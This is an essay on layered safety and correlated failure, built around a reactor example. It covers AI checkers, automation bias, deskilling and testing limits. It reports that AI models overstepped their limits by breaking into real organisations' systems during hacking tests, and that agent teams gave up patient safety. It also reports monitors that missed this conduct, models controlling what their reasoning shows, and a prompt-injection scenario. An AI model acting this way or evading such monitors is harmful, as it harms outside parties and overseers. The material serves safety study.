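| Fast upsets hard for the shutdown, easy for the operator | 0.55 in 1,000 | about 18,000 years |
| Sludge disables both in 1 upset in 100 | 11 in 1,000 | about 900 years |

An engineer who knows only the two averages cannot tell which row describes the plant. Testing the layers together may give only weak evidence of how often both fail. In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) describe a protection system with two channels, either of which can shut the plant down. Suppose that in 10,000 realistic test demands one channel fails 10 times and the other 5 times, but never together. If the channels failed independently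 at those rates, both would fail about 1 time in 2 million. But an assessor who began by treating every possible degree of overlap as equally likely could be 95% sure only that both fail less than about 1 time in 5,600. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for systems that have to be extremely reliable.

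### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

AI makes it easy to produce many versions of a program, or many opinions on a question. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Working from the original specification, 23 models wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the same kind of entry test. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The main cause was again a mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

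Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times in the million cases, while the average group of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but left the widely shared one in place. These results therefore don't support estimating a group's failure rate by multiplying the rates of its three programs.

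*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and 12 large language models. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Asking a model to be unconventional made almost no difference. The programs' failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary inputs. Protective layers mostly have to act in unusual conditions, so an average over ordinary inputs probably overstates how independently they fail.

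Similar patterns appear when models answer questions instead of writing code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

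More capable models make fewer mistakes, so two of them may still be wrong together less often overall. But a second model is less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven developers' families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r*, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

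*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent. The test deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so "wrong" is less clear-cut than it would be in a chemical plant. But by the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent votes.

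Models' forecasting errors are also more closely correlated than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

Some evidence suggests that different models often make different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested three newer models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on checking other AI systems' work against a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks, because each model was strict or lenient in its own way. Whether that overlap is more than chance would produce depends on how often each model errs. Two independent checkers that were each wrong a tenth of the time would share only about 5% of their combined errors, and checkers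 that were wrong more often would share more. The result still casts some doubt on the claim that frontier models inevitably make the same mistakes, and it suggests that engineers should measure the overlap on their own task instead of relying on a figure from another.

### Using one AI to check another

Companies increasingly use one model to check another's work, and a check of this kind works only when the two disagree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often it fails. If two models accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

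*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the reactor has an AI that accepts 5% of false sensor readings as true, and a second AI that checks it and accepts 10%. If their errors were independent, both would accept 0.5% of false readings. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, which is five times what a designer would expect from multiplying the two rates. The second AI still catches about half of the first one's errors, but with independent errors it would catch 90%.

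Buying the two models from different developers may do little to stop them from failing together. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered about as much as the correlation, so a less accurate checker from another developer can be the worse choice.

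Letting a model check its own answers is riskier. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model wrote each one. For all six, the odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the error was their own than when it was another model's. Goel and colleagues found a milder bias of the same kind. AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy.

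Adding more checkers of the same kind soon stops helping, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models a series of AI checks in which the chance of missing an error varies from case to case. Each check removes mostly easy errors, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones the checker nearly always accepts. The paper therefore recommends testing a checker on actual mistakes made by the AI it will check, because a checker that is excellent at spotting random errors can be poor at spotting those.

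Majority voting can also do harm. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding AI judges with shared blind spots can make a wrong answer more likely to pass. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions.

A safety system can let any one of several AI checkers stop the process, as the reactor's monitor and shutdown each can, instead of requiring a majority vote. Imperfect diversity is more useful in this design because only one checker has to detect the problem. The design also produces more false alarms, which can lead people to switch a protection off, as the F-16's designers knew.

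### Alignment methods with the same weaknesses

AI companies also use layers of protection in alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. No current method guarantees good behaviour, so developers combine several and hope that one will work where another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether that hope is justified.

Dung and Mai compare seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies now train models. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the highly rated ones. In the second, an AI rates the answers using written principles. In the third, a weaker supervisor is used to train a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model will learn what the supervisor meant without copying the supervisor's mistakes.

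According to their analysis, five of the seven conditions could defeat all three methods. Capabilities might grow too far or too suddenly for the feedback to remain accurate. A model might learn early on to pretend to share its developers' goals. Later training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, might make it misbehave broadly. Judging an answer might be nearly as hard as producing it. A model that behaved well in training might generalise dangerously to new situations. Combining the three methods therefore gives less protection than three independent methods would.

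Other combinations look better in theory, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns in a network's internal activity, which might correct a model that later training had spoiled. Dung and Mai expect only dangerous generalisation to make both fail. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

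Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory, and some of its entries are debatable. The table and the text are inconsistent about whether one method, iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deception and to collusion between AI systems. More importantly, two methods can be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail on different occasions, so a count of shared weaknesses does not measure how correlated their failures are. The comparison also leaves out monitoring and other outside controls, which Dung and Mai consider promising because they work differently. Their reasoning therefore favours the approach of the previous section, since a model learning to deceive its trainers cannot cause a burst disc to fail.

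### Failures that somebody looks for

The calculations so far treat demands as chance events, but an attacker chooses them. Suppose three independent layers each miss 1 harmful input in 10, so that 1 in 1,000 gets past all three. That is good protection against accidents, but an attacker who can make 1,000 different attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and with 3,000 attempts the chance is 95%. An attacker who finds an input that works can reuse it, and for that input the layers' probability of failure on demand is close to 1. Diversity therefore makes the attacker's search longer but does not prevent it from succeeding, even when the layers are fully independent.

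Language models are especially exposed to this because they receive both instructions and information as text. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody hides an instruction in a web page, email or document, and a model that was only supposed to read the text may follow the instruction. Suppose the reactor's AI controller reads maintenance reports, and a hostile contractor has hidden a line in one of them saying that this week's high temperature readings come from a faulty sensor. If a second AI checks the controller's decisions by reading the same report, that line may mislead both, and two layers would fail together. Testing with ordinary reports would not have revealed this weakness. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) notes that even a single token, the word or fragment of a word that a model processes as a unit, can fool some AI judges.

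The best defences work even if the model falls for the trick. One is to give the model only the access its job requires. If the controller can adjust the cooling only within a fixed range and cannot silence the alarm, the false report can do only limited damage. Another is to keep a layer that never reads the attacker's text. The reactor's original shutdown responds to temperature, so the wording of a report cannot affect it as long as the AI cannot alter its settings. To cause an explosion, an attacker would have to defeat the shutdown some other way, which probably requires access to the plant and different skills.

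These defences suit a reactor better than an AI assistant that reads strangers' emails and acts on them. Every permission the assistant loses makes it less useful, and there may be no simple physical quantity, like temperature, that shows when something has gone wrong.

An AI can also find gaps in its protections without an attacker. If it keeps trying different ways to complete a task, it may use whatever route those protections leave open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes three cases, found in a review of test records, in which the company's Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. That September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth case, which the first search, carried out by AI, had missed.

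All four incidents happened in tests of hacking ability built by one outside partner, in which a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. A third stopped after identifying the systems as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran that part of the test.

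Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After investigating further, it judged the behaviour misaligned. It identified recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which a model discounted evidence that its surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

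A shared supplier's mistake had removed one protective layer in all four cases, and the company had deliberately left off another. That left only the model's own judgement, at a moment when its task made it more likely to exploit the gap. An engineer can fairly reply that a properly isolated network would have prevented the incidents, and Anthropic agrees.

The company also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the behaviour. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught it reliably. But one type of monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, it also misclassified the setting as simulated. This is a common-cause failure between an AI and its AI checker, caused by giving the checker the AI's own account of events. A monitor that checked only network traffic would not have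 had that weakness.

Anthropic argues that isolation can only be one layer of protection, and that a model should behave well when the other layers fail. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world, partly because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the test was a simulation. If the 30% figure held in the real world, the model's judgement would fail three times as often as the reactor's operator, who misses 1 alarm in 10.

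## Whether people still catch errors when AI assists them

In most of the calculations so far, the reactor's operator misses 1 alarm in 10, with or without AI. But AI can change that rate even if the plant's equipment stays the same.

Suppose the AI controller runs the process so smoothly that the operator stops paying close attention and misses half the alarms. The accident rate becomes

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005 accidents a year

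or one in 2,000 years instead of one in 10,000. Accidents are five times as frequent, even though every machine works exactly as well as before. To make up for this, the AI would have to prevent four upsets in five. The damage does have a limit. If the operator missed every alarm, accidents would be ten times as frequent and no more, as long as the shutdown stayed independent. Where a person is the last layer, nothing limits the damage in this way.

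Companies often make a person the last safeguard. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, observe that partial automation of tasks such as diagnosis and driving has so far assumed "human oversight as a central risk mitigation measure". Governments make the same assumption when they promise that a human will always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Habli and colleagues think AI makes human oversight less reliable because people often cannot tell how an AI system reached its decision, and because staff in some organisations don't feel safe disagreeing with the system.

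### Following the machine and missing what it misses

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it misses, when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people do a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events that it failed to mention (errors of omission) and followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and fully reliable instruments (errors of commission).

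If an operator at the reactor silenced an alarm because the AI classified it as false, even though the pressure gauge was climbing, that would be an error of commission. If the operator never looked at the gauge because the AI had reported nothing, that would be an error of omission.

Relying on a machine can also be sensible. An operator who is right 90% of the time will make fewer mistakes by deferring to an AI that is right 98% of the time. But an operator who always defers catches none of the AI's errors, and so is no longer a separate safeguard. Reliance is justified as long as the operator still notices evidence that the AI is wrong and acts on it.

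Even an AI that makes people less watchful can improve safety if the AI misses few dangers. Suppose the reactor gains an AI system that highlights dangerous upsets on the operator's screen. The operator then misses 5 of every 100 upsets the AI highlights and 60 of every 100 it doesn't.

| Share of upsets the AI highlights | Share the operator misses overall | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
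| No AI | 10% | 10,000 years |
| 99% | 5.6% | about 18,000 years |
| 95% | 7.8% | about 13,000 years |
| 80% | 16% | about 6,300 years |

The plant becomes safer only if the AI highlights more than about 91% of dangerous upsets. In every row with AI, the operator is six times as likely as before to miss an upset that the AI missed. If the shutdown also handles those upsets badly, the true figures are worse than those in the table, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave.

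### Why automation makes the operator's job harder

The classic explanation of these problems is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about chemical plants and cockpits. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't automate, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Operators rarely have to take over, and when they do, something has usually gone wrong already. They then need more skill than usual, but skills fade without practice. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may make it swing too, and will then struggle to tell whether the cause is a fault or clumsy handling.

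Operators who have to take over suddenly also know too little about what the process has been doing. Bainbridge writes that operators in plants run by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Operators responding to an alarm in an automated plant have no time to prepare this way.

Watching is also harder than it sounds. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If sludge slowly builds up in the reactor, an AI controller might open the cooling valve a little further each day, and the temperature would look normal until the valve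 was fully open.

Bainbridge's last difficulty applies especially well to AI. If a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, the person supervising the computer has no good way to know which of its decisions to accept.

Her paper is an argument supported by examples and other people's experiments, and does not measure how large these effects are. It suggests that early experience with automation can mislead, because the first supervisors of an automated plant learned their skills by running it by hand, and their successors will not have had that practice.

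### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medicine now provides much of the experimental evidence, partly because researchers can plant errors in written cases without endangering patients. In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six such cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included judging its output critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

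The researchers gave half the doctors AI suggestions that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points in those cases.

This trial is good evidence that wrong advice misleads doctors even after training, but it doesn't show that they would have done better without AI. Both groups used AI, so the gap between them combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, adds that the trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every doctor had taken it.

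Sánchez also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Real products are wrong far less often. Rarer errors would mislead readers less often but might also make them less alert, so it is hard to tell how well these figures apply to real clinics.

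A smaller study measured errors of omission by having ten British breast-screening readers examine 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Without the prompts, the median reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, but with them only 39%. The reactor's operator, who misses 60 in 100 of the upsets that the AI doesn't highlight, is modelled on these readers. Sánchez treats the result only as a signal, because the study was small and its organisers had chosen many cases that the AI got wrong.

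People over-rely on each other too. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and the doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Replacing a colleague's second opinion with an equally accurate AI's may therefore do little harm. The risk is greater where AI advises on decisions that people used to make alone.

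Evidence from ordinary practice is mixed. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* studies an AI adviser in 16 Kenyan clinics, using a panel of doctors to review 1,469 patient records. The AI made a harmful recommendation in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinician's final record. By this measure, clinicians failed to stop 58% of the AI's harmful errors. But in 118 other cases, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that the final record fully dealt with. By a simple count, the adviser may have done more good than harm, though this count ignores how serious each error was.

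*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, is more reassuring. The researchers found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's input and those of doctors who did not. They took this as strong evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. However, this comparison did not measure how often the doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes.

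### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are worse than an AI at a task are also poor at judging when to overrule it.

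Trials with doctors fit this pattern. In one by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* cites a later trial in which AI improved doctors' performance on treatment decisions, but doctors with AI still did no better than the AI alone.

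Comparing a person and an AI working together with the better of the two working alone is a stricter test than the safety claim requires. The baseline here is people working alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combinations outperformed them on average. The stricter comparison is evidence against the belief that keeping a person involved always makes an AI system safer. The study also measured average performance, which may be a poor guide to how people respond to a rare emergency.

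Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A doctor can recheck a spot the AI has marked on an image, which may be why AI has helped doctors find polyps and, in a large Swedish trial, breast cancers. Checking a complete diagnosis, however, takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would be easy to apply at the reactor. The AI could report that two thermometers give different readings, which the operator can check, rather than only that the alarm is false.

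### Colonoscopy after a period with AI

Bainbridge's warning about lost practice is harder to test, because researchers have to measure people's performance after the AI is switched off. They can do this in colonoscopy, where a doctor inspects the bowel through a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

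*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

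The fall is large, but loss of skill is only one possible cause. Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the periods before and after. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations nearly doubled, and busier doctors may have spent less time looking. The researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that other differences probably remain. She also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find.

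The study's results for examinations *with* AI also support this doubt. After AI was introduced, these examinations found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. A review of 44 randomized trials, cited by Zhou, found that AI raises the detection rate from about 37% to 45%. If AI helped in Poland too, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The data also fit the explanation Budzyń and colleagues suggest, that the trials overstated AI's benefit because doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it.

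Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Across 4,712 examinations, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were good at finding adenomas before AI continued to find them at a higher rate. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, cautions that the research team included developers of the AI system and that none of the doctors were beginners.

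*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often 13 Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
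| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before, so the inexperienced doctors' gain didn't last. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23%, so the study can't rule out a moderate loss of skill.

Together, these studies don't establish that using AI reduces doctors' skill in colonoscopy, but the Polish result seems to be a reason to run better trials. The automation in these studies was also mild. The doctors still guided the camera and searched the bowel themselves, and the AI only highlighted spots on the screen. An operator whose AI controller runs every batch gets far less practice, so Bainbridge's argument may apply more strongly to the reactor operator than to these doctors.

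### Ways to keep people alert

The most direct experimental support is for showing people how uncertain the AI is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases, three of them with errors planted in ChatGPT's advice. Half the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

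The researchers calculated the traffic light by averaging the ratings of three other language models, which are probably worse at spotting ChatGPT's own mistakes than planted ones. If these models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light may be green, and a doctor who has learned to trust it will be less likely to look further.

Another proposal is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the AI's. In Sánchez's description of good practice, doctors form their own hypotheses first and then treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence. An operator who has already recorded that an upset looks real has a disagreement to settle if they then see a message calling it a false alarm. The idea is sensible, but it takes time and rests mainly on reasoning, since Sánchez presents it as part of a conceptual framework and not as a tested remedy.

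Trainers can plant errors in AI advice so that people learn from experience that it is sometimes wrong. This is probably best done in a simulator. Bainbridge warns against artificially making a computer fail more often in live operation, because the operator will stop trusting it. Distrust can also hurt performance. She cites a study in which a computer aid made operators perform worse, because they still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

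Bainbridge's main remedy is regular practice without the automation. She suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't practical. A crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should also cover general problem-solving. Operators of the most successful automated plants may need the most training, because they get the least practice from real alarms.

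After AI was introduced, doctors in the Polish study still performed nearly half of their examinations without it, so they had plenty of practice. Either practice alone did not prevent them from losing skill, or the fall in detection probably had another cause.

Some emergencies develop too fast for any of these measures to work. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge argues that the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Similarly, the reactor's designer can rely little on the operator and make the shutdown reliable enough without one. If the operator might miss half the alarms, reducing the shutdown's failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500 restores the original accident rate.

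### AI agents that leave the checking to others

AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools, don't get bored when they supervise, but they can also check less when others share the task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

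Teams of agents usually gave up more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

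Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research showing that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was much weaker in the recommender task, where it held consistently for only one model.

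Each agent's behaviour can be reasonable on its own. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrote other agents' work without permission could be dangerous. But a harm caused by the whole system may fall outside every agent's assigned task.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. This made most teams nearly as safe as a single agent, although one model still fell 8 points short on the recommender task. The experiments covered only Anthropic's Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

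The reactor could develop the same problem if separate AI agents ran the batches, planned the maintenance and reviewed the alarms. All of them might detect that the vessel was cooling more slowly than before, and each might leave the problem to the others. The arrangement that worked best for Srinivasan and colleagues would give one agent the explicit task of checking the whole plant and the authority to act on what it found.

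## What can be proved about a component nobody fully understands

Every calculation for the reactor has needed a failure rate for each layer. Engineers can estimate one for a valve from maintenance records and one for an operator from drills. They also know how the valve works, so they know most of the ways it can fail. They mostly don't know how an AI component works, and much of what regulators accept as proof of safety depends on that knowledge.

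### What opacity takes away

The reactor's original shutdown is easy to explain. A sensor reads the temperature, a circuit compares it with a limit and cuts the power, and a spring closes the feed valve. An engineer who follows these steps can say why the shutdown will work even during an upset that nobody has tested.

A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program changes them until the network's outputs match a large set of examples. The hope, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, is that a network that works on its training examples will also work on similar ones, but there is no strong method to guarantee this. Researchers have started to link groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby considered this work still some way short of the understanding that a safety case needs.

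Hazard analysis is probably affected least. In one common method, analysts consider what would happen if each output of a system were late, wrong or absent. That works for a command to a valve. But an AI that writes a summary for the next shift can also produce something fluent and false, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding conditions such as "is a lie" and "is biased". They think analysts can still foresee the hazards of an AI with one specific job, often by imagining a careless or malicious person doing it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and in less than a day a group of users taught it to post racist messages. Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have anticipated that. For a general-purpose model, analysts would have to consider every job anyone might give it.

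Opacity is a bigger problem for verification. To verify conventional software, engineers show that its specification meets the safety requirements, that the program does what the specification says, and that anything else in the program is harmless. A neural network usually has no specification apart from its training examples, and no lines of code to check against a specification. Showing that everything else is harmless looks hopeless for a large language model, since nearly all of its abilities have nothing to do with reactors.

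Even a simple precaution is hard to verify. Developers who want a model to ignore race can delete race from the training data, but the model may infer it from postcodes. Researchers can prove that small changes to an image will not change a network's label for it, but so far only for fairly simple networks, and such a proof does not show that the label is correct.

When conventional software causes an accident, investigators can often trace the error to particular instructions, as they did with the Therac-25. The Uber crash was harder to explain fully. Bloomfield and Rushby partly blame the way the car combined its sensors, giving priority first to one and then to another. Engineers can correct that design fault. But for about a second the classifier for the laser sensor switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other", and engineers cannot tell why from a log of its outputs. Retraining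 might fix such a fault, but it also changes the network's behaviour in situations that nobody was trying to fix.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to offer a way round this problem because a monitoring model or an investigator can read it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that such checks are getting less dependable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make monitoring possible as the institute tested new models before release, and found that many were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning shows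 when asked to.

The institute was less pessimistic about current systems in May. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, judges that existing oversight methods largely work well today. But they work because current models reason in text that people can read, and the experts disagreed about whether future models will. A safety case that relies on written reasoning therefore needs fresh evidence for each new model.

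Plants have relied on human operators for over a century even though nobody can inspect an operator's brain, which is a fair point in defense of AI. But people change little from one generation to the next, so old records are a decent guide to how new operators will perform, while a company may replace an AI model several times in a few years. Engineers also claim very little for operators. The reactor's safety case requires its operator to catch only 9 alarms in 10.

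### Why testing cannot fill the gap

If nobody can explain why a component works, the obvious alternative is to try it many times. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each demand, and one demand has no effect on the next. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, a tester needs a run of passes so long that a component as bad as *p* would manage it at most 5% of the time:

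(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides, and using the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, gives

*n* ≥ ln 20 / *p* ≈ 3/*p*

The table shows this for the reactor's shutdown, a shutdown a hundred times as reliable, and an airliner, assuming a simulator can run one demand every ten minutes, day and night.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed | Time it takes |
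|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | 299 demands | 2 days |
| Fails less than 1 time in 10,000 | about 30,000 demands | 7 months |
| Fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | about 340,000 years |

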